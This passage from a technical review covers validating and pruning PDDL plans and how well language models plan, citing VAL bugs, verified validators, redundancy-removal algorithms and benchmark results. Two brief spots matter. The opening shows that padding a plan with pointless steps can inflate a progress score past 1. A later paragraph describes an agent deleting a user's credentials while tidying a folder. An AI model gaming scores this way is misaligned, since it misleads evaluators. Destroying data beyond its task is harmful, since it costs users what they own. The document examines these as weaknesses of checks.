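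Fan and colleagues divide by the reference length so that a model cannot raise its score by writing shorter plans, but adding pointless steps can still raise it. Suppose the reference solution is the robot's four-step plan. A plan that only grabs the sample, moves to the office and drops the sample fails at its second step because the office is locked, so its progress is 2/4. If the detour and the photograph are added before the move, the same fault occurs at step 5 and the formula gives 5/4. Progress should not exceed 1, so the padded plan would presumably get the maximum. Successful plans all earn the same reward, with or without pointless steps.

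The percentages in each class can also mislead, because each plan gets only one label. In a block-stacking domain, none of the plans from the untrained Qwen3-14B counted as safety violations, but 90% had format errors, so VAL could not execute them. Fan and colleagues give a similar warning about another model, which had a low rate of safety violations because most of its plans failed early.

### Bugs in VAL and verified validators

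VAL is an optimised C++ program, and a bug in it can produce a wrong verdict even when the plan and the task model are right. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL confused certain facts whose object names are identical when joined together, so it treated the precondition `(P OA OB)` as satisfied if the state contained `(P O AOB)`. It also sometimes rejected a valid plan that included an action without preconditions. On the competition tasks, it crashed on 111 plans, about 8% of the total, that other validators accepted. A script that counts anything except an explicit pass as a failure would record such a crash as a faulty plan. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs, so later versions may behave better.

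To rule out errors of this kind, Abdulaziz and Lammich built a validator in Isabelle/HOL, a *theorem prover* (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). They defined a valid plan mathematically in 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL. They then wrote an efficient checker and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the task is well-formed and the plan is valid under that definition. The proof covers every plan in the supported part of PDDL, not only those that someone has tested. It does not cover the parser that reads the files, and people still have to judge whether the definition is right.

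The verified validator was about as fast as VAL and took about five seconds to check its slowest plan. It did not support durative actions. Abdulaziz and Koller added support for them in a later validator, which agreed with VAL on every test plan and never took more than a second.

Other projects use Lean, another theorem prover. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) converts PDDL tasks into Lean and includes a proof that any plan passing the Lean check also solves the original task. *LeanPlan* (2026) includes a proof that any plan its search returns leads from the initial state to a goal. A further Lean program, *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, checks evidence that a task has no plan, which a validator like VAL cannot establish by rejecting individual plans.

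### Home-made simulators

Some researchers write their own simulator, as Mantenoglou and colleagues did for LexiCon. Special rules are easy to add to a small custom program. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) wrote one for *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, which tests whether language models plan worse when the names of facts and actions are meaningless. Like VAL, their program checks the form of each step, its preconditions and the final goal. It also rejects any action name that was not in the renamed task shown to the model, then converts the remaining steps back to the original names.

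A new simulator, however, hasn't had VAL's years of use, so its developers have to test it themselves. For a different part of their study, Debnath and colleagues rebuilt the list of possible actions in each of seven domains and replayed 1,006 optimal plans with it. Every plan reached its goal. This is good evidence that the lists don't cause false rejections, but a program that accepted every plan would also pass this test. Detecting false acceptances also requires testing broken plans, such as the robot's plan without the unlocking step.

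### What a pass certifies

A pass from a correctly working validator guarantees that the robot can carry out the formal plan and that the goal will hold at the end, provided that the world starts in the state listed in the problem file and every action requires and changes exactly what the domain file lists. VAL cannot test either condition, because it compares the plan only with the files.

Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, measured how much this matters when a language model writes the files. GPT-4o wrote both files for each of 100 block-stacking tasks, and a planning program found a plan for 64 of them. They then used VAL to check the plans against a *reference model*, a task model written or checked by people, and 60 passed. The other four should pass a check against GPT-4o's own files, because the planning program derived them from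 those files.

VAL can also pass a plan that is longer than necessary. Its validation procedure does not search for a better plan, although *Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, 2022) describes VAL as checking both validity and optimality. Judging optimality requires a separate planning program to find the shortest plan, and *Plansformer* used Fast Downward to generate optimal plans for comparison. For the robot, such a program would find a four-step plan, so the seven-step plan is three steps too long. This difference does not show which steps can be deleted, or whether any can. The five-step plan through the archive was also too long, but none of its steps could be removed.

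## Finding steps that nothing in the plan needs

Once VAL has passed a plan, a second analysis can look for removable steps. Three of Fink and Yang's grades of justification matter most here:

- A step is *backward justified* if it supplies a fact to the goal or to another backward justified step.
- A step is *well justified* if deleting it, and nothing else, makes the plan invalid.
- A plan is *perfectly justified* if it has no removable steps, whether alone or in sets.

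If a plan is perfectly justified, all its steps are well justified, and if all its steps are well justified, they are all backward justified too. The second implication can fail for a single step. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a well-justified step need not belong to a chain of causal links ending at the goal. Suppose the robot had to switch on its camera before photographing the lab, but nobody needs the photograph. Switching on the camera is still well justified, because deleting only that step would leave the photograph unsupported. A program that deletes steps one at a time should therefore start again after each successful deletion, since the camera step can be deleted once the photograph has been removed.

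### Tracing each fact to its supplier

The backward test needs the plan's causal links. *LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system that supervises robots while they carry out a plan, has a simple way to build them. For each precondition of a step, it searches backwards through the earlier steps for the nearest one that adds the required fact, with no step in between removing it, and links the two. Links from the initial state begin at a dummy node called START, and links to the goal end at one called GOAL.

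LOGIV's plans come from LAMA, a classical planner, not from a language model, and LOGIV builds the links only after VAL has validated the plan. But the method needs only a valid formal plan, so it works just as well on one that a language model wrote. For the robot's seven steps, it gives 14 links, one for each of the 13 preconditions and one for the goal.

| Where the fact is needed | Fact and supplier |
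|---|---|
| Goal | item-at sample office (step 7) |
| 7. Drop the sample | robot-at office (step 6); holding sample (step 4) |
| 6. Move to the office | robot-at lab (step 2); open office (step 3) |
| 5. Photograph the lab | robot-at lab (step 2) |
| 4. Grab the sample | robot-at lab (step 2); item-at sample lab, hand-free (START) |
| 3. Unlock the office | has-key (START) |
| 2. Move back to the lab | robot-at archive (step 1); open lab (START) |
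| 1. Move to the archive | robot-at lab, open archive (START) |

To find the backward justified steps, a program starts at the goal and follows the links. The goal leads to step 7, which leads to steps 6 and 4. These lead to steps 3 and 2, and step 2 leads to step 1. The program doesn't reach only one step, the photograph, because neither a later step nor the goal uses `(photographed lab)`.

The links also help explain a plan. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions. The most common kind, with 75 questions, was about why the plan used a particular action. From the links, we can explain the unlocking step well: it opens the office so that the robot can enter and drop the sample there. But the links show only how the plan uses a step, not whether it needs the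 step. We can therefore explain the pointless step 1 just as fluently, by saying that the robot went to the archive so that it could come back to the lab, where it had to be to grab the sample.

### Deleting one step at a time

Fink and Yang illustrate the weakness of the backward test with a kettle of hot water. A plan pours the water into a cup and then heats the cup in a microwave. Microwaving is the last step that makes the water hot, so it counts as achieving the goal and is backward justified, even though the water was already hot and the plan works without that step.

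The single-deletion test finds unneeded steps by removing one step at a time, running the rest of the plan, and checking whether it still reaches the goal. On the robot's plan, this takes seven short runs, and only the photograph step can be removed. The table compares these results with those from trying every set of steps.

| Part of the plan | Chain of links to the goal? | Can one step go alone? | Can the steps go as a set? |
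|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph (5) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trip to the archive and back (1, 2) | Yes | No | Yes, together |
| Unlock, grab, move, drop (3, 4, 6, 7) | Yes | No | No |

The photograph fails every test of justification, while the trip passes the two quick ones and fails only the strictest. The choice of test also matters for explaining plans. Sreedharan and colleagues report that work on such explanations mostly relies on the single-deletion test, under which both halves of the trip count as required.

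A list of individually removable steps can also be misleading. In another of Fink and Yang's examples, somebody heats a kettle of cold water on the stove, pours the water into a cup, and then puts the cup in the microwave. Either heating step can be removed, but removing both leaves the water cold. A reader who sees both steps listed as removable may delete both. It is safer to report sets of steps that can be removed together, and to run the shortened plan through the validator again.

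### Why testing every set is hard

For a plan of *n* steps, the single-deletion test needs *n* runs. Testing every set of steps needs 2ⁿ − 1 runs, which is 127 for the robot's seven-step plan and about 10³⁰ for a plan of 100 steps. Testing small sets does little to show whether a larger set can be deleted. For example, if the robot made a round trip through ten rooms, deleting any one, two or five of those moves would break the plan, but deleting the whole trip would not.

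A cleverer method might avoid trying every set, but probably not in all cases. Deciding whether a plan contains any deletable set is *NP-complete*. A computer can quickly check a proposed set by running the plan without those steps, but deciding whether such a set exists is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. A method that always decided this quickly would also solve many well-known scheduling and logic problems quickly, and nobody knows of one. Fink's 1992 master's thesis contains the proof of hardness, which holds even for plans that are simple sequences.

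A program can prove that a plan has removable steps by producing the shorter plan, but there is in general no comparably short proof that a plan has none. NP-completeness describes the worst case, however, and ordinary plans are much easier to check.

### Action elimination

*Action elimination* is a fast procedure that catches many removable sets without trying them all. Fink and Yang described it under the name greedy justification, and Nakhost and Müller rediscovered it in 2010 and gave it its present name. Balyo, Chrpa and Kilani (2014), in *On Different Strategies for Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans*, give pseudocode for it, which in plainer notation runs as follows:

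```
s := initial state
i := 1
while i <= length of plan:
    mark step i
    t := s
    for each later step j, in order:
        if step j is possible in t:
            t := state after doing step j in t
        else:
            mark step j
    if the goal holds in t:
        delete all marked steps from the plan
    else:
        remove all marks
        s := state after doing step i in s
        i := i + 1
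return plan
```

When deleting a step makes a later step impossible, the inner loop leaves out that step too and continues through the plan. The procedure deletes the whole group if and only if the remaining steps still reach the goal. After a successful deletion, *i* stays the same because a new step has moved into that position.

On the robot's plan, the procedure makes six trials.

| Step on trial | Later steps that become impossible | Goal reached? | Result |
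|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the archive | Move back to the lab | Yes | Delete both |
| Unlock the office | Move to the office, drop the sample | No | Keep |
| Grab the sample | Drop the sample | No | Keep |
| Photograph the lab | None | Yes | Delete |
| Move to the office | Drop the sample | No | Keep |
| Drop the sample | None | No | Keep |

The very first trial removes the whole detour, and at the end only the four necessary steps remain.

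The procedure works here because the second half of the trip depends on the first. It can fail when the useless steps don't depend on each other like this. Suppose the lab has a cabinet with two closed latches, and the goal also requires both to be closed at the end. A single lever closes them, and it moves only when both are open. A plan opens the left latch, opens the right latch, pulls the lever, and then delivers the sample in four steps. The first three steps could all be deleted. But if action elimination tries deleting the step that opens the left latch, the lever can no longer be pulled, so that step is deleted too, while the right latch is still opened and never closed. The goal fails, so the procedure keeps the step. The same happens with the right latch, and deleting only the lever step leaves both latches open. Running the procedure again changes nothing. The plan also passes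 the backward test and the single-deletion test.

A second run removes other leftover steps. Suppose the robot fetches some tape, tears the label off the sample and tapes it back on, and the goal requires a labelled sample. Without the tape, the label would stay off, so the procedure keeps the fetching step. It then deletes the tearing and taping steps as a pair. The robot no longer needs the tape, but the procedure has already moved past the fetching step.

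A plan may still be poor even when no more steps can be removed. Balyo and colleagues give the example of a traveller on a ring of places who goes from the first place straight to the last, comes back, and then walks the long way round to the last place again. With ten places, action elimination deletes the first two moves and leaves nine, although the first move alone would have been enough. Both shortened plans are perfectly justified, because no steps can be removed from either, yet one is nine times as long as the other.

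Balyo and colleagues proposed a second version, which tries every starting step, deletes the group with the highest total cost, and repeats until it finds no more groups to delete. This version removes the unneeded steps in the tape example but not in the latches example. They tested both versions on plans from three classical planners, in 26 combinations of planner and domain. The original version removed as much cost as possible in 18 combinations, and the second version did so in 21. Some of the shortfalls were large. On one planner's solutions to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, each version removed steps with a total cost of 58, when the best possible was 102. Action elimination is therefore a good first check for idle steps. Any steps it deletes were removable, but a plan it leaves unchanged may still contain removable steps.

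### Exact methods

To find out how much the fast methods miss, Balyo and colleagues translated the problem into logic. In their encoding, each step of the plan has a variable that is true if the step stays. Further variables record which supplier provides each required fact. For the robot to grab the sample, for instance, it must be in the lab, either because it never left or because step 2 brought it back. Writing *k*₁ for "step 1 stays", and so on, this gives

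*k*₄ → (*never left* ∨ *came back*)

*never left* → ¬*k*₁

*came back* → *k*₂

where → means "implies", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Step 2 in turn requires the robot to be in the archive, which only step 1 can bring about, so *k*₂ → *k*₁. Taken together, these rules leave two possibilities if the robot is to grab the sample: both moves stay or both go.

Such rules are *hard*, meaning that every solution must satisfy them. For each step, the encoding adds a *soft* rule that the step should be removed. A MaxSAT solver then satisfies all the hard rules and as many of the soft ones as it can. For the robot, it would remove steps 1, 2 and 5. If steps have different costs, the soft rules can be weighted so that the solver removes the steps with the greatest total cost. Unlike action elimination, this method would also find the three latch steps, because it evaluates them together.

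Most of the runs took under a second, even though the problem is NP-complete. The slowest case was a group of 17 Sokoban plans, which took 250 seconds in total when the solver minimised cost.

Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025), in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, express the problem as a planning task instead. The new task goes through the old plan from beginning to end and offers two actions at each position: apply the step or skip it. In PDDL, the actions for the robot's first step could look like this:

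```
(:action apply-1
  :precondition (and (position-0) (robot-at lab) (open archive))
  :effect (and (not (position-0)) (position-1)
               (not (robot-at lab)) (robot-at archive)))

(:action skip-1
  :precondition (position-0)
  :effect (and (not (position-0)) (position-1)))
```

Skipping a step has zero cost, and applying it has the step's original cost. The goal is the original goal plus reaching the last position. An ordinary optimal planner then finds the valid selection of steps with the lowest total cost. In the robot's case, it skips steps 1, 2 and 5 and applies the rest, for a total cost of four.

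Salerno and colleagues speed up the search by first identifying steps that every valid selection must contain. Only step 7 puts the sample in the office, so it must stay. Only step 6 takes the robot to the office, only step 4 puts the sample in its hand, and only step 3 opens the office, so these must stay too. That leaves three undecided steps and eight combinations instead of 128. On their 700 test plans, an extended form of this reasoning showed that 86.5% of steps were indispensable on average. In five of the 17 domains, it showed that every step of every plan was indispensable, which proves those plans perfectly justified without any search.

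With half an hour per plan, the apply-or-skip planning method solved 688 of the 700 cases and the MaxSAT method solved 687. The planning method was faster in 608 cases and the MaxSAT method in 77. The difference became much larger when Salerno and colleagues altered one domain so that an agent had to refuel after every move. Every move then used fuel that every later move needed, and the number of logical rules grew sharply. The MaxSAT method ran out of memory on every plan, some of which had thousands of steps, while the planning method solved them all.

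In the experiments, removable steps made up on average about 4% of the steps in plans from two fast classical planners, 12% for a third and 23% for a fourth. A removable step in a language model's plan therefore doesn't indicate a fault peculiar to language models, since programs that search mechanically for any route to the goal also produce such steps.

Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, adapted the apply-or-skip idea to the related problem of choosing what to keep when a plan's budget shrinks and some goals must be dropped. Each goal has a value, and the method selects the steps that achieve the greatest value within the budget. They wrote the choice as an *integer program*, a set of inequalities whose variables are 0 or 1, and then refined it to track each fact only at the points where some step could change it. This made the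 program 6.3 times faster at the median than tracking every fact at every step. The refined version solved all 266 test problems at each of three budgets, including plans of up to 3,537 steps, while the unrefined version solved 255.

However, the refined program cannot detect removable steps without a change. It maximises value and does not penalise spending within the budget, so with a large enough budget it may return the original plan, including the photograph. Finding removable steps would require making every goal compulsory and minimising the number of steps, and the reported tests do not cover that version.

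### What the verdict leaves out

All these methods judge a step against the stated goal. Salerno and colleagues measured how strongly the verdict depends on that goal by deleting part of it and leaving the plans unchanged. They counted only the most obvious kind of idle step, one whose effects are used only by other steps of the same kind, if at all.

| Share of the goal kept | Obviously idle steps |
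|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% |
| 75% | 12.1% |
| 50% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 41.1% |

They had plan reuse in mind, where someone wants only part of what an old plan achieved, but the same numbers apply when a goal is missing from the problem file by mistake. In one farming domain, deleting a quarter of the goal raised the share from 0% to 95%. If an analysis suddenly flags much of a sensible-looking plan, an incomplete goal is a more likely explanation than many pointless steps.

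Steps that only check something can be flagged as unnecessary even when they are useful. Suppose the robot reads the label before grabbing the sample, to make sure that it has the right one. Classical planning assumes complete knowledge of the initial state, so reading the label supplies no fact that a later step needs. Every method therefore flags it as removable, though a person might well consider it the most sensible step in the plan. This can be fixed by writing the requirement into the task model, for instance by making `(label-checked sample)` a precondition of grabbing, so that a causal link connects the two steps.

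Safety margins can also appear unnecessary. If a robot charges its battery before setting off, but the formal model doesn't include the battery, the charging step is removable. Someone may heat water twice out of carelessness, or as a backup because they distrust the stove, and the formal plan is the same in both cases. Removing redundant steps can also make a plan less flexible. Noor and Siddiqui (2026), in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, study plans that leave the order of some steps open so that a robot can adapt to delays. They warn that a more compact plan may need more constraints on the order of its steps, though they still consider the removal worthwhile.

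The opposite error is to trust a step because the plan needs it. A step is justified if the plan needs something it supplies, whatever else the step does. If the robot broke down the office door instead of unlocking it, the step would still supply `(open office)` and could not be removed without breaking the plan. Whether a harmful action can be removed can also depend on how the plan divides the work into steps. In the folder-tidying task of Qu and colleagues, deleting the credentials was a separate step, so it could be removed. If an agent instead deletes the whole folder with one command, the goal requires that command, and the credentials are lost as a side effect of a perfectly justified plan.

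Comparing the initial and final states can reveal such side effects, provided that the domain file lists them. For the robot's four-step plan, the comparison shows that the sample has moved, as intended, but also that the robot is now in the office and that the office is unlocked. The goal did not require the office to stay unlocked, and no test of justification would have flagged it.

### Plans that are not valid

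Every grade of justification is defined only for valid plans, because asking whether a plan still works without step 5 makes no sense if it already fails. A program that doesn't check validity first can still produce an answer. For example, if the robot's plan lacks the unlocking step, no deletion can make the goal reachable, so every trial in action elimination fails and the procedure keeps every step, including the detour and the photograph. The output then looks like that of a plan without removable steps. The program must therefore validate the plan first and report the result as undefined if validation fails.

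A program can still find steps whose effects nothing uses just by comparing the lists of effects and preconditions, without executing the plan. This would flag the photograph.

Deleting steps can also repair an invalid plan. Suppose the archive is locked, so the robot's first step is unsupported and VAL rejects the plan. The plan works without the two moves. The basic apply-or-skip encoding does not require the original plan to be valid, so a planner can use it to search for a selection of steps that works. If the planner finds one, the fault was in steps that the task did not need. If it proves that none exists, as with the missing unlocking step, someone has to add or change a step.

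Another option is to assume the missing fact. If the analysis treats the office as open from the start, the plan without the unlocking step becomes valid, and steps 1, 2 and 5 can be removed. This result is provisional because it may depend on how the plan is repaired. If the robot had no key and the only one hung in the archive, the repair would be to pick it up there, so the trip there, which had seemed unnecessary, would be needed.

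### Plans with uncertain outcomes

When an action can have more than one result, a plan takes the form of a *policy*, which assigns an action to each situation that may arise. Simply deleting an action from a policy doesn't work, because the policy has no instruction for the situation that would follow. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore consider every course of events that leads from the given situation to the goal, and call a step required if removing it would break all of them.

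In their daily planner example, the donut order counts as required because it is useful whichever donuts the bakery supplies. They may be maple-glazed, or strawberry with a coupon for a milkshake. Each kind can help bribe a different security guard, and either bribe gives access to the executive car park.

To test a step, Sreedharan and colleagues build an ordinary planning task with two copies of every fact. One copy tracks the situation, so that the policy continues as before. The other tracks what the actions contribute, with the tested step contributing nothing. If this task has no solution, the step is required. In five standard domains, between 75% and 100% of the steps in a planner's policies were required. The test took one to three seconds on average in four of the domains and 81 seconds in the fifth, where some problems had hundreds of thousands of facts.

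The test checks only single steps, so it would miss a detour like the robot's. It also counts a step as required only if removing it breaks the plan in every possible course of events, which excludes some precautions. Packing a spare tyre, for example, does not count as required, because the plan works without it if no tyre bursts. A weaker rule would keep the spare tyre by counting any step that at least one possible course of events depends on. Sreedharan and colleagues mention this rule but leave it for later work.

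## How often language models' plans contain unsupported or removable steps

An unsupported step can occur in any plan, but only a valid plan can have a removable step, so the two rates have different denominators. If most of a model's plans fail, few can be checked for removable steps. A better model could produce more removable steps in total simply because more of its plans are valid.

### A test with hidden task models

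In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published a study that reports both validity and length for the same plans. They used 50 tasks in five domains. Three are old standards: Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Gripper (carrying balls between rooms), and Logistics (delivering packages by truck and plane). Two are new: LoadBalancing (assigning network traffic to servers) and Hospital (finding suitable beds for patients). Ten tasks have no solution, and the other 40 need between 2 and 63 steps.

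The models received only prose instructions, which stated what every action requires. A model that proposed an unsupported step had therefore overlooked part of the instructions, unless the instructions were wrong. The researchers checked the instructions by hand against the PDDL files but do not rule out remaining errors. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, older models not trained for long reasoning, because the six prompting strategies were meant for such models. The strategies ranged from asking for a plan to Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes several continuations, scores them and keeps the best.

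This gave 960 answers for the solvable tasks. Depending on the strategy, 46 to 64% of the plans contained an unsupported step, and these plans made up 89% of all failures. Another 2.5 to 9% ran to the end but did not reach the goal, and 1.3% of the answers were malformed.

GPT-4o did best when told to think step by step, solving 31 of the 40 tasks, compared with 23 when asked directly. The same instruction helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but not Flash-Lite. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, since 40 tasks are enough to detect only large effects. The choice of model mattered more than the prompting strategy. Averaged over the strategies, the weakest model solved 17% of the tasks and the strongest 61%.

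Counting only unsupported steps can make a weak model look better than it is. When asked directly, Flash-Lite wrote executable plans for 45% of the tasks, but only 25% reached the goal. The rates also exclude unsolvable tasks, where any plan must fail. The models recognised that no plan existed in only 22 of 240 attempts, so the share of faulty plans in practice also depends on how often people pose such tasks.

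Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also let the same models act one step at a time in a simulator, where they could inspect the current state. The best agent solved only 40% of the solvable tasks, even though an agent could have done at least as well as before by planning everything first and then carrying out the plan. An unsupported action ended about two thirds of the attempts, and the agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions. The simulator stopped at the first impossible action, which is stricter than many real settings, where an agent would see an error message and could try something else.

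### What plan length implies about removable steps

In the offline test, 83% of the valid plans had the shortest possible length, which the researchers knew from an exhaustive search. These plans cannot contain removable steps, because removing them would leave a valid plan shorter than the shortest possible one. So at most 17% of the valid plans contained removable steps.

The true share may be lower, because a plan can be longer than the shortest possible one and still be perfectly justified, like the robot's five-step route through the archive. The argument also relies on every action having the same cost. If taking photographs had zero cost, a minimum-cost plan could include any number of them.

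About 38% of all 960 answers were valid, so the bound implies that at most 6.5% of all answers were valid plans with removable steps, whereas about 55% contained an unsupported step. This comparison may understate how common removable steps were, since the invalid plans may also have had many of them.

The study's efficiency score gives a second bound, this time on the number of steps. For a valid plan of *n* steps, the score is *L*/*n*, where *L* is the length of the shortest plan. Deletion can never leave fewer than *L* steps, so

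share of removable steps ≤ (*n* − *L*)/*n* = 1 − score.

The valid plans had an average score of 0.95, so on average at most about 5% of a plan's steps were removable. Salerno and colleagues found that about 4% of steps were removable in plans from two fast classical planners, and up to 23% in plans from others. By this measure, the language models' valid plans did not have unusually many removable steps. The comparison is rough, though, because many of the planners' tasks were much larger. Extra steps also give a plan more chances to fail, so the plans with the most extra steps may have been invalid and left out of the average.

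The extra steps were concentrated in a minority of plans. Since 83% of the valid plans scored 1, the rest must have averaged about 0.7 for the overall average to be 0.95, which corresponds to using ten steps where seven would have been enough.

### How far a plan runs before it fails

In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) counted how many actions in a language model's plan VAL could execute before reaching an impossible one, since a plan that fails late may be easier to repair than one that fails immediately. They tested Blocksworld and Logistics with four kinds of prompt. Only 21.9% of the language models' plans were valid. On average, VAL could execute 2.65 actions, while a classical planner's plans for the same tasks averaged 8.4 actions.

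| Model | Valid, Blocksworld | Steps run, Blocksworld | Valid, Logistics | Steps run, Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94% | 4.8 | 64% | 9.4 |
| o3-mini | 79% | 4.2 | 45% | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 4.2 | 20% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 2.5 | 9% | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.8 | 6% | 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 1.1 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1% | 0.3 | 4% | 1.9 |

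The average step counts include valid plans, so the 4.8 for o4-mini mostly reflects how short the Blocksworld plans are. In Blocksworld, more than half of the weaker models' plans had an impossible first action. Many of the stronger models' plans ran to the end, but most of their remaining plans also failed at the first action. These failures don't look like a model gradually losing track of the situation.

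Armony and colleagues also tested whether part of a failed plan would work. They kept only the steps that best matched the classical planner's solution, without adding or changing any. In Blocksworld, this raised o3-mini's share of valid plans from 79% to 100%, so its failed plans contained a complete solution plus extra steps that made the plan invalid. The share rose from 14% to 27% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 31% to 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An analysis of valid plans alone would miss these extra steps.

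Some of the extra steps may come from the software that extracted plans from the answers. All of o3-mini's original plans were valid when it received the task in PDDL, but only 46% were valid when it had to describe the state after each step. Answers with these descriptions contain much more text that an extractor could mistake for actions.

Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, compared nine models in five domains by the share of planned actions that could be executed. This share was 73% for o1, 51% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and 14% for Llama 405B. But o1 and Claude both solved 63% of tasks. The share of executable actions is therefore not a reliable measure of the share of valid plans, since one early mistake in a long plan can make many later actions impossible.

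The prompt required the models to give a reason for every action and to state that the action was correct. Six out of seven of Llama's steps still could not run, so a written reason is poor evidence that a step has support.

### From o1 to frontier models

Rates for older models are a poor guide to rates for newer ones. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the best ordinary language model of the time solved 62.6% of a set of small Blocksworld tasks, but no such model solved as many as 5% when the same tasks used unfamiliar names.

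In *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, o1-mini and o1-preview on about ten tasks in each of six domains. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 40% of the tasks, o1-mini solved 60% and o1-preview solved all of them, though one of o1-preview's plans had an unnecessary step. In two other domains, one about mixing drinks and one about building structures from blocks, every plan from all three models broke at least one rule.

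Their results for the Grippers domain show that valid plans can often be too long. GPT-4 solved 70% of the tasks but found a shortest plan for only 20%, so about five of its seven valid plans were longer than necessary. In one of these, the robot moved to another room for no reason. All of o1-mini's valid plans were optimal, while o1-preview solved more tasks (90%) but found a shortest plan for fewer (70%). In one task, the balls were already where they belonged and the correct plan was to do nothing, but o1-preview misread the goal and planned to carry them to the other room. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the 17% bound from the later study doesn't hold for every model and domain.

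More recent models solve much larger tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked all plans with VAL. Their Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in earlier tests. The models received the PDDL files and could not use tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

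| System | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. A task can also go unsolved because the plan misses the goal or the model runs out of tokens, so not every unsolved task involves an unsupported step.

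These results also cast doubt on some of the lower scores from earlier tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28 of the 45 large Blocksworld tasks, but Armony and colleagues had found that only 31% of its plans for much smaller tasks were valid. Differences in the prompt, the settings or how the plans were extracted probably explain much of the gap. In the earlier test, the model's success rate in Blocksworld ranged from 8% with a prose description and no example to 43% with PDDL and an example.

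Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, so a plan they counted as a success could contain any number of removable steps. Such steps might occur in Blocksworld, where they observed that Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. If a tower was already correct, the steps that take it apart and rebuild it can all be deleted together.

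But the same strategy can also waste steps that no deletion can remove. Suppose block *x* is on *y*, block *w* is on *z*, and the goal is to have *x* on *z*. Unstacking everything first gives this plan:

```
unstack x y
put-down x
unstack w z
put-down w
pick-up x
stack x z
```

Clearing *z* first and then moving *x* directly would take four steps, but nothing can be deleted from the six-step plan. If the arm doesn't put *x* down, it can't pick up *w*. Without the first step, *x* is still on *y* when the arm is supposed to pick it up from the table. The plan is therefore perfectly justified, even though it is 50% longer than the shortest one.

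None of these studies reports running action elimination or an exact method on a language model's plans. Doing so would take little compute, because only about 60 valid plans in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues were longer than necessary, and the exact methods can usually handle much longer plans in seconds.

### Other meanings of "redundant"

Some studies report redundant steps but use the word differently. Armony and colleagues match each generated action with the most similar unused action in the reference plan, and label any unmatched generated actions "redundant". The label means only that a step has no counterpart in that reference plan, even if the task has other solutions.

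Their own example shows the difference. The task is to rearrange three blocks, and the generated plan, which is invalid from its first step, contains these four actions in a row:

```
(stack c a)
(unstack c a)
(put-down c)
(pick-up b)
```

The first two steps cancel each other out, but neither gets the label, because each matches a step in the reference plan. The third does get it, although putting down *c* frees the arm to pick up *b* in the next step. The label therefore works well for measuring distance from a reference solution, but not for measuring how often steps are removable.

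In *LAMB*, a study of agent memory, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) count agents' redundant actions. They define an action as redundant if it reveals nothing new, causes no change relevant to the task, and satisfies no precondition of a later step. They judge redundancy by what the agent could have known beforehand, so searching an unexplored room is not redundant just because the room turned out to be empty. The table lists their five categories, with robot examples and the corresponding fault in a formal plan for each.

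| Category | Example | In a formal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Re-observation | Reading the sample's label twice | Removable |
| Unnecessary search | Searching the archive after finding the sample in the lab | Removable |
| Unnecessary manipulation | Taking the sample out of the office after delivering it | Removable, or the goal fails |
| Failed retry | Trying the locked door again without unlocking it | Unsupported |
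| Repeated operation | Unlocking an office that is already open | Removable, or unsupported if the task model requires a locked door |

This definition handles information better than classical planning does. Under it, reading the label once would not be redundant. However, the third condition has the same weakness as the backward test. Taken literally, it would not count the robot's trip to the archive as redundant, even though Ding and colleagues say that avoidable detours are redundant.

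In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, about half of an untrained Qwen3-8B agent's actions were redundant. The rate was 34% for an earlier method that keeps a written summary of progress and 16% for LAMB, the researchers' own system. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school experiments, the rates were 36%, 5% and 9%, respectively. The earlier method had the lowest rate there but solved fewer tasks than LAMB (61.5% compared with 83.5%), so a lower redundancy rate does not necessarily mean a better agent.

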